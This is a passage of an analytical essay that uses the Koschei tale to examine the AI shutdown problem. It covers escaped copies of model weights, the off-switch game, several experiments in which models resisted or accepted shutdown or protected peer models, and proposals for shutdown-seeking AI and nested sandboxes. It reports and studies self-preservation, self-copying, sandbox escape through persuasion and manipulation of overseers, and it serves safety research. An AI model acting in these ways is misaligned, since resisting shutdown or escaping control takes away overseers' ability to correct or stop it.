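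This argument is strongest on the difficulty of finding every copy. But a copy of the weights does nothing until a person or another program runs it on suitable hardware, and a large model needs a lot of hardware. Authorities might therefore be able to limit an escaped model by watching who uses large amounts of computing power, even if they never found all the files. Sourbut considered licensing and monitoring computing power, but thought it would probably be too little, too late once a system was already copying itself. The effectiveness of such monitoring would depend on how small a machine could run the model and whether countries cooperated.

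In a test described in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, AI models copied themselves to other machines when instructed to. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to show that the model left no copy of itself on anyone else's computer, and that every developer should have to do the same after any escape. Its author did not think a hidden copy was especially likely, but saw the requirement as an obvious precaution.

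The demand is reasonable but hard to meet in full. A search of other people's computers could never cover all of them. Records of the data leaving OpenAI's own servers would be better evidence, because a large model's weights make an enormous file. The records would be convincing only if they covered every route out and the model could not alter them.

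## How well the tale fits an AI that avoids shutdown

Sourbut and Leike could write about losing control of an AI system without assuming that it would try to stay on. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot, one it pursues because it serves another goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that even a robot completely indifferent between life and death would have to avoid death if dying would stop it from doing its job.

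The best-known example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's robot that fetches coffee. Conitzer (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. An intelligent enough robot will understand that it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes part of fetching coffee. Russell thinks the same is true of curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and "more or less any definite objective". The robot doesn't need feelings about death for this to happen, since "wanting" to stay on is shorthand for acting in ways that keep it on.

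Koschei seems to want life for its own sake. He has hidden his death before the tales begin, and no teller mentions a task that he must stay alive to finish. This is a serious mismatch with the AI case, and it is falsely reassuring. Anyone who pictures the danger as a mechanical Koschei may conclude that engineers only have to leave out the fear of death. The coffee robot is a reply to some people who have argued that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

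The argument has a gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that survival can help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. Even if survival would be useful, we can't conclude that the agent will resist shutdown without knowing what else it cares about and how much. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would ruin many goals, so an agent might well accept shutdown to avoid causing one. I think this limits the argument but doesn't refute it, since the argument would still apply to a robot that cared only about coffee.

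### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the question as a small game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The payoff is zero if the robot ends up off, and otherwise it is whatever the plan is worth to the human. The robot aims to do well by the human but may be unsure what the human wants.

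Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows whether the plan is good, the human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

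If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10 but expects the human to stop it by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the switch, even though it is still trying to help.

The table extends the example to robots with different levels of confidence. The last column gives the highest rate of human error, in either direction, at which waiting is at least as good as the alternatives.

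| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain how the plan will turn out has a reason to wait only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the game to represent more carefully what each player knows. It also warns that a robot may not wait if it is too certain and knows that people are irrational.

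A robot that is certain of its own judgment is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. But a robot that was wrongly confident would treat a competent adult the same way.

Koschei resembles the robot that is sure of itself, because no decision by Prince Ivan could persuade him that he ought to die. He is worse in one respect, because he works for himself and Ivan's good judgement would be no use to him. The robot in the game works for the human, so a wiser human would give it more reason to wait. Making an AI less sure of itself would therefore help only if it already aimed at what people want.

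### Layers, copies and chains

Koschei's killer has to get through every layer around a single egg, whereas anyone trying to delete a model that has spread has to find every copy. If each of five layers stops half of those who reach it, about 3% of attempts to kill Koschei will succeed. If a search has a 90% chance of finding any given copy, it has about a 0.003% chance of finding all 100. Koschei would need about fifteen such layers to be equally safe.

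These figures are only illustrations. Like the Future of Humanity Institute's calculations for backup copies, they assume independence, which fails if one answer or one set of records gives everything away. Copies also have the advantage that a running system could make more of them during the search, whereas Koschei's protections stay the same while Ivan is on his way to the oak.

Ivan has to find the death that Koschei has hidden, whereas people build an AI's off-switch and so know where it is from the start. Their problem is keeping it working. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists ways an advanced agent might interfere with shutdown, including disabling the switch, making promises or threats, and copying itself to new servers. Of these, copying comes closest to putting the developer in Ivan's position, looking for something in an unknown place.

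For an AI that people still control, the chained Koschei of "Marya Morevna" is a better comparison than the egg. His captor knows exactly where he is, and he gets out using only his voice, by asking for water. Conitzer describes a similar weakness in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run software they don't trust. A sandbox that allowed no contact would make the AI useless, so it needs some opening, perhaps only text messages. The AI could use those messages to persuade a person to change something outside.

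### Do models accept shutdown?

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues tested whether AI models resist shutdown in a study from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad's account, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

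Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown came before everything else. Thorstad objects that this was one task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

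Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a post by the company's interpretability team, offers a simpler explanation. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, without being told clearly which mattered more. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time under the original instructions and 84% when they included a warning to allow shutdown. When the team stated plainly that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 even after learning that a newer model would replace it.

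In a further test, the team asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Koschei would presumably always resist death, whereas a coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. The results therefore count against the idea that these models have survival as a final goal, but not against Russell's argument, which predicts resistance while there is still work to do.

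A commenter on the post made much the same point, that clear instructions might outweigh the model's reasons for staying on without showing that it had none. A member of the team replied that the results required only the narrow reasoning that shutdown would prevent this particular task, and gave no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The commenter thought the narrow reasoning was worrying enough, because a more capable model could apply it to many more tasks. That seems right as a concern about future models, but the experiment can't show how strong the tendency will become. Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret.

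A larger test from October 2026 avoids some of these problems. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software work and gave the models a way to check whether a request came from the trusted operator. It tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using tasks from two standard benchmarks and a collection of real conversations with developers. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% and 3.6% on the benchmarks and 1.4% on the conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

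Doubt about who had sent the request explains only some of the failures. On the benchmark with the highest rate, 39% of the non-compliant replies called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. That figure may overstate the resistance, because nearly a fifth of the non-compliant replies in this group agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing.

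Without the check, models had to guess, and Fable 5's non-compliance on the same benchmark rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also hid false stop requests in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A good off-switch has to work only for the right people. One that works for anyone has the same defect as Koschei's egg, which gives power to whoever gets hold of it.

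Biyani and colleagues acknowledge their test covers only what happens once a request arrives. A model that manipulated people into never asking would get a perfect score. That would be closer to Koschei's strategy, since he tries to make sure nobody is in a position to demand his death, rather than refusing when asked.

Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would protect each other. They had seven leading models work for a fictional company on tasks where following orders would lead to another AI being shut down (Toback, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, 2026). Models sometimes defied the orders, a behaviour the researchers called "peer-preservation". Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting peers (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

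When models protect another AI from shutdown, their behaviour fits neither Koschei nor the simple version of the coffee argument. Koschei protects only himself, and a robot can still fetch coffee after someone turns off its neighbour. The models might have treated the other AI as useful to their work, or they might have imitated the loyalty that people show each other in the text they learned from. Nobody asked for the behaviour, but that doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

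Anthropic has offered this second kind of explanation for a different set of tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, in some cases to avoid shutdown. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It reported that the behaviour disappeared in later models, which it had trained partly on examples of ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI. That is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence about the cause, since better examples could correct a habit whatever its origin. Even if a model learned to resist shutdown from frightening stories, it would still be resisting shutdown.

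### Designs that reverse Koschei's motive

If almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, one answer is to build an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown, as Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. To get useful work from it, people would put the off-switch out of its reach and offer access in return for completed tasks.

In one example, developers fear that an AI will learn to hack, so they lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI develops the skill, it will open the safe and turn itself off instead of using the skill against people. This reverses Koschei's arrangement, since people hide the AI's death and the AI looks for it.

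Shutting down is also an attractive goal because an AI that achieves it can't go on doing anything. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips could never be completely sure it had succeeded, so it might go on checking and making more indefinitely.

The main objection to an AI that wants to be shut down is that it would manipulate people into doing it. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015. Goldstein and Robinson reply that successful manipulation would end in a shutdown, which does little harm beyond the loss of the AI's work. This seems too optimistic. Frightening people is a good way to make them turn off a machine, and the AI might do real damage before they turned it off.

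Conitzer takes such dangers more seriously, noting that developers would not want the AI to shut itself down by blowing up the world. His version puts one sandbox inside another, with an easy-to-press shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak so that an AI capable enough to be dangerous can break out of it and press the button. A less capable AI would give up and work on a second goal that people had set.

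Conitzer proves informally that this setup would prevent dangerous AI, but only under strong assumptions. The designers must foresee every dangerous ability and provide a way out that requires less ability. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test an AI that can reach the button but isn't yet dangerous. That AI must press the button at once, and people must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose expensive new model had just turned itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

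Thornley wants a useful agent that neither seeks shutdown nor avoids it. His theorems show why this is difficult. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it that way, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient it is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

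His proposed solution is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between longer and shorter runs. It would rather make five paperclips than four in an hour, but it would have no preference between an hour's run and a day's run, however many paperclips it made in each. The hope is that such an agent would not sacrifice even one paperclip to change how long it was likely to run, and so would not go to the trouble of guarding its off-switch as Koschei did by hiding his death in a chest.

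Thorstad describes an early test by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. The agents learned to choose between long and short games almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If pressing the button would let the agent collect a thousand more coins, an ordinary agent would press it, while Thornley's would still leave the choice to chance. In practice, people could recover some of that loss by deciding how long the agent should run. This would help less with jobs in which the agent has to look after itself, such as crossing a busy road to make a delivery.
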